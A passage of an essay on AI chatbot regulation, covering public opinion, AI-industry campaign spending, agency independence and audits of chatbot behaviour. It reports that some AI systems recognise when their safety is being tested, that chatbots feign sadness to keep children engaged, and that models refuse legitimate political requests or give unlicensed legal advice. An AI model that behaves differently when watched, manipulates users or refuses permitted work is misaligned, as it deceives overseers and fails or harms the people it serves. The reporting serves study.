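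Deciding which of the public's wishes to follow is also difficult. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what people value from the preferences their choices show, which also reflect impulse, addiction and social pressure. A girl who talks to a chatbot every evening may like it, or she may wish she could stop. A company can't tell which by measuring the time she spends. A legislature can at least ask her, though Edelman and colleagues warn that democratic feedback takes years or decades to work.

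### How closely legislatures follow opinion

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with the law on 39 policies in the American states, including abortion, health care and education. National surveys usually include too few people from small states to measure opinion there. So Lax and Phillips estimated how opinion varied with age, sex, race, education and home state, then used census figures to work out what each state's population probably thought.

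Lax and Phillips found that state law matched the majority's view only about half the time, but that states were much more likely to have a policy if more of their residents supported it. Both findings can be true if, for example, every state bans flattering chatbots only once 70% of its residents want a ban. The bans then follow opinion closely, but every state with support between 50% and 70% goes against its majority.

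Policy matched public opinion more closely on issues that got more public attention and in states with more professional legislatures, those with longer sessions, better pay and more staff. This gives reason to expect a weaker match from South Dakota's part-time legislature than from California's. It also suggests that the answer to a prominent question, such as whether chatbots may encourage suicide, will be closer to public opinion than the answer to an obscure one, such as how long they may remember a conversation.

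Congress has a worse reputation, largely because of *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed national policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. They compared the views of people with middle incomes with those of people richer than 90% of the population, and measured which interest groups supported or opposed each proposal. Once they accounted for the rich and the interest groups, the average citizen's views had almost no effect on whether a proposal was adopted.

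Critics accept the data but dispute what they show. In 2015, Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that the statistical test tends to underestimate the average citizen's influence, partly because rich and middle-income people agree so often. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%.

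So the middle class often gets what it wants, even if that's because richer people want the same thing. Rich and middle-class parents may well agree on protecting children from chatbots. The finding about interest groups is harder to set aside, because AI companies, unlike lonely teenagers, are well organised.

### Whose comments change a rule

Businesses comment on proposed American regulations more than anyone else. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee studied comments on 40 fairly obscure rules from four federal agencies. Businesses sent more than half of the comments, and public interest groups sent a small share. The agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, particularly when the businesses agreed with one another.

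This could be a sign of capture, or businesses may have supplied better evidence. A company knows its software, so it can raise more objections that an agency must answer than a parent can. Either way, the procedure favors people who can afford to write a detailed comment. New York's legislature similarly depended on interest groups for expertise.

An agency also can't treat public comments as votes. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million supporting the repeal, and one college student generated more than 7 million opposing it. Language models make convincing fakes even easier to produce. An agency that wants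 to know how many parents would accept a warm chatbot should commission a survey.

### What the polls ask

Polls consistently find that Americans want AI regulation. The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In results published in April 2025, 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far. Gallup asked about 3,100 adults that spring to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules, and 9% chose faster development.

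Americans are less sure who should write the rules. In the same Gallup survey, where respondents could choose more than one answer, about half said the government should, and about half said companies should write a shared set together. Only about one in six wanted each company to write its own, which is how behaviour specifications work now. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety, independent experts were the most popular choice, ahead of the government.

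People can hold these opinions without caring much about them, and a legislator can fairly safely ignore a majority if few of its members will base their vote on the issue. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cites a March 2026 NBC News poll in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. She also cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by the research firm Blue Rose, in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th out of 39.

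General support for regulation also reveals little about particular rulings. Take five voters and a bill with three clauses, which ban flattery, personal opinions and long memory:

| Voter | Flattery ban | Opinion ban | Memory limit | Whole bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | For | For | Against | For |
| B | Against | For | For | For |
| C | For | Against | For | For |
| D | Against | Against | Against | Against |
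| E | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Result | Fails 2–3 | Fails 2–3 | Fails 2–3 | Passes 3–2 |

If voters support a bill whenever they like most of its clauses, the bill can pass even though a majority opposes each clause. New York's law has twelve clauses, enough for this to happen. A poll could check whether the public supports the individual rules by describing a conversation and asking what the chatbot should say. The poll would also have to mention the drawbacks, since a parent who likes a memory limit may change her mind when she learns that it could make the chatbot forget a suicidal message from the night before.

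### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores sponsored the chatbot bill in New York's Assembly while running for Congress in Manhattan. He had also co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) attributes the campaign against him to anger over his AI legislation.

The money came from super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

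Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

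Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, and groups that favoured stricter regulation spent more than that to support him. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million, and Rogelberg puts the total from all such groups at $19 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who led by 39% to 35% with 85% of the votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

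The result is weak evidence that voters oppose AI regulation, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and said after his victory that he wouldn't take his cues from either company. He was also helped by a $10 million contribution from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who said Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin has an interest in that account because his group campaigns for AI safety laws. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* says it is unclear whether the attention helped or hurt Bores.

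The spending may matter more for its effect on other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly a signal that a legislator who regulates AI without the industry's input will become a target. Bores warned that the attacks would deter others. They don't seem to have deterred the Assembly, which passed his chatbot bill unanimously 18 days before the primary. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. He made an issue of AI money in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. But nobody can count the bills that legislators didn't introduce because they feared becoming targets.

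The industry did no better in November. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the whole election cycle, according to a count cited by Stan. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Democrats won control of Congress, and in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributes their win partly to anger about data centres. That anger doesn't show how voters want chatbots to behave, because a voter who objects to a data centre next door may have no opinion on whether ChatGPT should flatter its users.

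Some of the winners owe the industry something their voters don't know about. An advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned artificial intelligence. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a branch of Leading the Future paid about $372,000 to air it. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Money spent on a candidate who was going to win anyway can't change the result, but it may help a lobbyist get a meeting with the winner. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes a similar contest at state level, where legislators pass most of the chatbot laws.

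### Presidential control of the agencies

Congress used to limit the president's power to fire some regulators. Five commissioners with seven-year terms ran the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

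In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three on 29 June. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, citing its distinct history, which a new AI regulator could hardly claim to share.

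The majority argued that officials whom the president can dismiss stay accountable to him, "and the President to the people". Voters who dislike an agency's ruling then know whom to blame. The majority also doubted that independent commissioners were ever above politics, since officials who don't answer to the president may defer to Congress instead.

However, a clearer mandate doesn't guarantee responsiveness to voters. They choose a president once every four years, based on the economy, immigration, wars and much else, and can't use the same vote to object to a policy on chatbots. Nor can they punish President Trump for such a policy at the next election, because he can't run again. Two days after the decision, the FTC announced the proposal on AI accuracy that he had asked for. His win in 2024 doesn't show that a majority of voters share the commission's view of accuracy.

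Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, feared that the ruling gave presidents "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" that they must carry out, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. A Congress considering a law on sycophancy can no longer choose a regulator with stable aims, because the next president might replace every member of the commission it trusted to enforce the law.

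The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners to be present for a decision, or a supermajority to approve it. If the law also reserved some seats for the other party, a supermajority rule could force the president's appointees to persuade at least one commissioner from that party. Such rules would slow the agency down, and speed is one of the main reasons to delegate. Congress could also take powers back, but Justice Neil Gorsuch expects a president would veto the attempt, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

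State officials are less exposed to this problem. New Yorkers elect their attorney general separately from the governor, who can't fire her over how she interprets the chatbot law.

### Rules for people who had no vote

About 20 million people live in New York, or roughly one in 400 of the world's population, but their legislature's ruling could affect what a chatbot says to a girl in Ohio or Manila. A developer can apply New York's rules only to users in New York, or save trouble by applying them to everyone. Companies often find it cheaper to follow the EU's rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect.

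How far a ruling spreads probably depends on how the developer complies. A developer can require an age check in one state but not the next, or give the model different standing instructions in different places. If it has to retrain the model to stop flattering people, it has more reason to release the same model everywhere. The Chinese refusal test could spread this way too. If a company trains a model to avoid certain political subjects and then offers it abroad, the model will also avoid those subjects with foreign users unless the company retrains it.

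The girl in Manila had no say in Albany or Beijing, but she had no say at OpenAI either, and without New York's law the company would have decided the matter for her. Foreign voters have at least argued about it in public, though they were thinking of their own children. A federal law that overrode the states would give the parents of the girl in Ohio as much say as New Yorkers. It could also take away a rule that New Yorkers had chosen, and it would do nothing for the girl in Manila.

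Her own government may have more influence than its size suggests. The Philippines blocked Grok for only five days in January before xAI agreed to remove some of its tools. A country can threaten to block a product as long as its people are willing to lose it for a while. That would be harder to ask of people who relied on it for work and school.

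## Do the rulings change what AI systems do?

Several people inside a company have to interpret a statute about chatbots before a child sees a different reply, and some of the statute's meaning can be lost in the process. This can happen even with one of the clearer duties, New York's ban on chatbots encouraging children to keep their conversations secret, which applies from 1 January 2027.

### From a clause to a reply

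A lawyer reads the clause first and decides what counts as encouragement. "Don't tell your mother about us" obviously does. But if a girl confides that she is gay and asks whether she has to tell her parents, many school counsellors would say "You can wait until you're ready", and a cautious lawyer might forbid a chatbot to say the same. The lawyer must also decide which products the law covers. New York's definition covers almost any chatbot, but under California's SB 243 the answer may depend on whether a customer's repeated conversations count as "sustained", as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out.

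Managers then turn the lawyer's advice into an instruction for engineers, perhaps "Never discourage a user under 18 from confiding in a trusted adult." That is easier to apply, but it leaves no room for the girl who isn't ready. Managers may also have to accept losing some business. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, cites the sponsor's memo on the bill, which describes chatbots that feign sadness when young users stop using them. He says such a design can look good in a company's engagement figures.

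Engineers can add a filter or retrain the model. A filter that searches for the word "secret" would block advice about a surprise party but allow "They don't understand you the way I do." ZwillGen, a technology law firm, thinks simple keyword filters probably won't satisfy SB 243's separate duty to measure suicidal thoughts by "evidence-based methods". Training can capture meaning better than a word list, but the model can apply what it learns too broadly. If raters reward every reply that sends a child to her parents, the model may give the same advice to a girl whose father hits her. New York's clause refers to suitable adults, apparently because its drafters had considered such cases.

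The company then tests the model, often with a list of single prompts. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines long conversations with vulnerable users. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika kept asking questions and staying present, and Character.AI mixed its strategies. The paper argues that shallow audits miss these patterns. Encouraging secrecy could easily be such a pattern, because a child who hears "I'm the one who really gets you" from a chatbot on forty evenings may become isolated even if no single message breaks the rule. Kolt and colleagues add that some AI systems can recognise when someone is testing their safety.

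After release, the company has to find breaches among millions of conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 breaks the secrecy rule, and a detector catches 90% of the breaches but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. Only about one flagged conversation in 112 would be a real breach, so staff would read many teenagers' private chats to find it. Outsiders will learn little from California's audits because they are confidential. An earlier version of SB 243 required regular independent audits with a public summary, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

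### Audits against the law

Published studies that test chatbots against the new companion laws are hard to find, likely in part because most of the laws haven't taken effect. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted three in force by September, in New York, California and Hawaii, and nine that take effect in 2027. Researchers also lack a common test. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reported in October that no existing benchmark tested companion apps and general-purpose models on the same conversations.

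Metaxa and Engler (2026) explain in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that if nobody asked a chatbot a question last month, nobody can find out now how it would have answered then. To find out whether New York's ban works, researchers therefore have to record before 1 January how chatbots talk to children.

One recent audit tests chatbots against a legal prohibition that long predates them, the ban in American states on practising law without a licence. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) put 65 legal problems to a range of chatbots in three-turn conversations and counted how often the replies amounted to legal advice, which strict compliance would rule out entirely. OpenAI's models gave such advice 76.1% of the time on average, the highest rate of any provider, and newer models did so more often than older ones. Models were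 also more likely to advise users who mentioned where they lived, although that detail could have been used to identify which state's ban applied.

This is weak evidence about the companion laws, because legislators wrote the licensing rules with people in mind, lawyers can dispute whether the rules bind software, and a tenant facing eviction may welcome the help. But it suggests that a ban has little effect on chatbots if officials seldom enforce it against them.

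Disclosure duties are easier to obey, and a company can obey them without changing much. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Some saw no notice, some saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI, and others were also told that it was trying to persuade them and what its instructions were. With the plain notice, the chatbot still moved opinions by 13.1 points, practically the same as with no notice. The fuller notice cut this to 6.3 points.

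The EU's rule requires only a plain notice, which may be enough to stop people from mistaking a machine for a person. Legislators who also hoped to make chatbots less influential will need a different rule. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) questions whether a single warning is enough for companion apps, which encourage long, frequent and intimate conversations. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes making disclosure part of the model's behaviour while still allowing role-play, but finds that doing this reliably in every kind of conversation is technically difficult.

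### Political slant after the federal order

Researchers measured the political slant of chatbots for years before President Trump's neutrality order of July 2025, so they should be able to compare answers from before and after it.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, five of them mainstream and two built for conservatives. The researchers asked each question three times and copied the wording of a 2024 analysis to make the results comparable. Of the mainstream chatbots, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. Its owner, Elon Musk, is a more likely cause than the order, because he had publicly called one of Grok's answers idiotic and promised to fix it.

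Even Grok's shift depends on which quiz is used. It appeared on the Political Compass Test, but Pew's quiz still classed Grok as an "establishment liberal". *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) points out that agreeing with everything on the Political Compass Test produces a right-leaning score. A model that had only become more agreeable would therefore seem to have become more conservative.

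*Changing Tunes* followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI more closely, asking them 200 questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged. The shifts often coincided with new model versions, which differ from old ones in many ways, so it is hard to tell whether the order caused the drift.

Most models still leaned left by June 2026, according to a *Washington Post* test of six models reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and Grok 4.3 did so in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used role-played scenarios, found that seven of eight models leaned left. Grok's average was slightly right of centre, but its answers varied too much to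 rule out chance.

The order may explain little of Gemini's balance. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the order, and the model received the highest neutrality score, 97%, in Anthropic's own tests, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the order, scored 94%, and Brookings found that it refused political questions far more often than its predecessor had. The Decoder suspects that the order prompted Anthropic's tests, though Anthropic didn't say so.

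There are good reasons to expect a small effect. The order governs what federal agencies buy, while these studies mostly tested models that anyone can use. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) also notes that a vendor may demonstrate neutrality by disclosing its system prompt or other documents, which relies on officials being able to judge a model by reading its instructions. A vendor could therefore comply without changing any of its model's answers. Officials also don't seem to have pressed every vendor equally. *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (2026), a Nextgov commentary by one of the Brookings researchers, says the Pentagon made no effort to push Grok towards neutrality.

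Better measurement would also help. The study of inferred auditors found that models' answers moved much further when the questioner seemed conservative than when they seemed left-leaning, so a quiz partly measures the model's guess about who is asking. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) explains that most audits ignore what a chatbot already knows about its user. Just before the November 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states put the same election questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating this design before and after a rule takes effect would test the rule much more fairly.

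Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, sends models the same queries on hundreds of topics every week, so it can catch changes that a single audit would miss. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion pills, GPT-5 began refusing more prompts about abortion. A week later the refusal rate was back to normal. Texas went on to pass the bill, so if OpenAI had been adapting to the law, the refusals should probably have lasted. Metaxa and Engler say they can't prove a cause from their data.

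The clearest sign that official rules change AI systems' answers comes from China. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which Chinese models such as DeepSeek's refused about a third of prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, far more than other models did. The research compares models from different countries, not answers before and after a rule took effect, and Chinese training texts could explain part of the gap. But Chinese companies have to pass a test of what their models refuse, whereas the American order mostly required vendors to hand over documents.

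### Withdrawals, age checks and regional versions

A company can also comply by removing the regulated feature. On 15 July, the day China's rules on companion services took effect, Xinhua (2026) reported in a story about the rules that the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features. In Chinese apps an "agent" is often a character that users create and chat with, so the new rules are a plausible reason for the suspensions, though Xinhua doesn't say that the rules caused them.

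In October 2025 Character.AI, an American company that makes AI companions, announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, citing questions from regulators as one reason, though no statute required the change. A withdrawal is the easiest response for outsiders to verify, but it also takes the product away from teenagers who were using it harmlessly.

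Age checks let a company leave its chatbot unchanged for adults. Under SB 243, several duties apply only when a company "knows" that a user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to find out. California's September 2026 law removes that incentive by requiring companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). If a company checks ages, a fifteen-year-old it mistakes for an adult still gets the old chatbot. If it makes a separate version for one state, a teenager there can also get the old chatbot by using software to disguise her location.

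Some companies will follow only the wording of a rule. A chatbot barred from saying it is sad could instead say "You'll lose your 40-day streak", which claims no emotion but may keep a young user online just as well.

### AI that consults the law itself

All these responses rely on the company to translate the law into a product. Some researchers want the AI to read the law too. Kolt and colleagues define this field, called legal alignment, as designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. A system that writes advertisements would avoid fraud, and one that builds websites would respect copyright, whether or not those laws formally apply to software.

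In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars argued that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) should refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. They were especially worried about governments. A leader who wants to arrest his opponents illegally needs police officers to do it, and some may refuse. Obedient AI agents would remove that obstacle. O'Keefe and his co-authors would therefore place legal duties on the agents themselves, without necessarily giving them rights.

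Kolt and colleagues describe further duties that designers could borrow from the law on human agents. An AI agent would have to stay within the authority its user gave it, ask for clarification in some situations, and follow rules about passing work to other agents. A duty of loyalty would require it to act in its user's best interests while avoiding wrongdoing. Legislators have moved slightly in this direction. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both cover the most advanced models, refer to the risk that a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Other offences are harder to adapt because they depend on what a person intended, and nobody has settled what intent means for software.

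A practical advantage of this approach is that if New York amended its secrecy clause, a chatbot that looked up the statute could follow the new text the same day, without retraining. But it would first have to know which law to look up. Suppose a girl from New York is visiting her grandmother in New Jersey, and the developer is in California with servers in Virginia. Kolt and colleagues list the locations of the user, the developer, the servers and the people affected as possible tests for which law applies, and these can point to four different legislatures.

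The chatbot would also have to read the statute correctly. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues asked language models whether legal terms covered particular situations. Changing the format of the question could reverse a model's answer, and the answers matched people's judgements only weakly to moderately. Those models are old now, and models beat experienced lawyers in Arbel and Hoffman's more recent contract test, which suggests that their legal reading has improved a great deal. Consistency still matters because a developer may deploy one model to millions of people, and if its reading changes with the phrasing of a question, two girls who ask the same thing in different words would get different rights.

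In 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to American federal judges. They varied both the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges had done roughly the opposite. People who want predictable law may prefer the model's approach, but it is less reassuring when the law is wrong or doesn't address the question.

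### Silent laws and unjust laws

Suppose there is no chatbot law in the state where the fifteen-year-old who asks if her chatbot cares about her lives. Caputo compares a model in this position to a judge with a new case, and draws on two accounts of what such a judge should do. Ronald Dworkin thought judges should look for the principles that best justify the existing law, and Cass Sunstein emphasises reasoning by analogy from earlier cases.

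Analogies don't settle her question, because they conflict. A shop may sell a doll that says "I love you" when a child squeezes it, which suggests that the chatbot may say it cares. But a fraudster who feigns love for money is breaking the law, and a companion app that charges by the month is somewhat like him. Principles such as honesty and kindness also conflict. The duty of loyalty is more helpful, because it would rule out affection meant to keep her paying or typing, but the chatbot would still have to judge whether a kind word tonight was in her interest.

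A human judge who decides such a case normally gives reasons, a higher court can reverse the decision, and later judges have to take account of it. A chatbot can answer thousands of girls privately without any of this happening. Caputo describes researchers working on collections of past cases that models could consult, which would make their answers more consistent. Somebody would still have to choose the cases, and if no legislature or court did, the developer probably would.

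An unjust law poses the opposite problem, because the AI has clear instructions but perhaps should not follow them. In 1850 the US Congress required citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. Some northerners refused, and some juries would not convict them. An AI agent that checked railway tickets and strictly followed federal law would have reported passengers who were escaping slavery.

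Restrictive laws may already be influencing models without anyone having decided that they should. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a paper from Meta's Oversight Board, researchers asked ten models from six developers to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand and cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which makes insulting the monarch a crime, even though the researchers sent their requests from Australia. The Board couldn't determine the cause and warns that a model's own explanation of a refusal is unreliable.

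Kolt and colleagues treat law as a minimum standard rather than a complete guide to good behaviour, and say its authority comes from legitimate, democratic institutions. That would exclude a dictator's decrees, but not the Fugitive Slave Act, which an elected Congress passed in 1850. Someone also has to decide which governments are legitimate, and if the developer decides, it regains much of the power that legal alignment was supposed to take away. International human rights law could provide an outside check. Anthropic included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in its first constitution for Claude, but not in the revised version.

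An AI agent could avoid some of this difficulty by refusing to commit serious crimes itself, such as violence, theft or hacking, but not enforcing every statute against its users. It would refuse a minister's order to break into an opponent's phone but would still write the flyer for someone in Australia.
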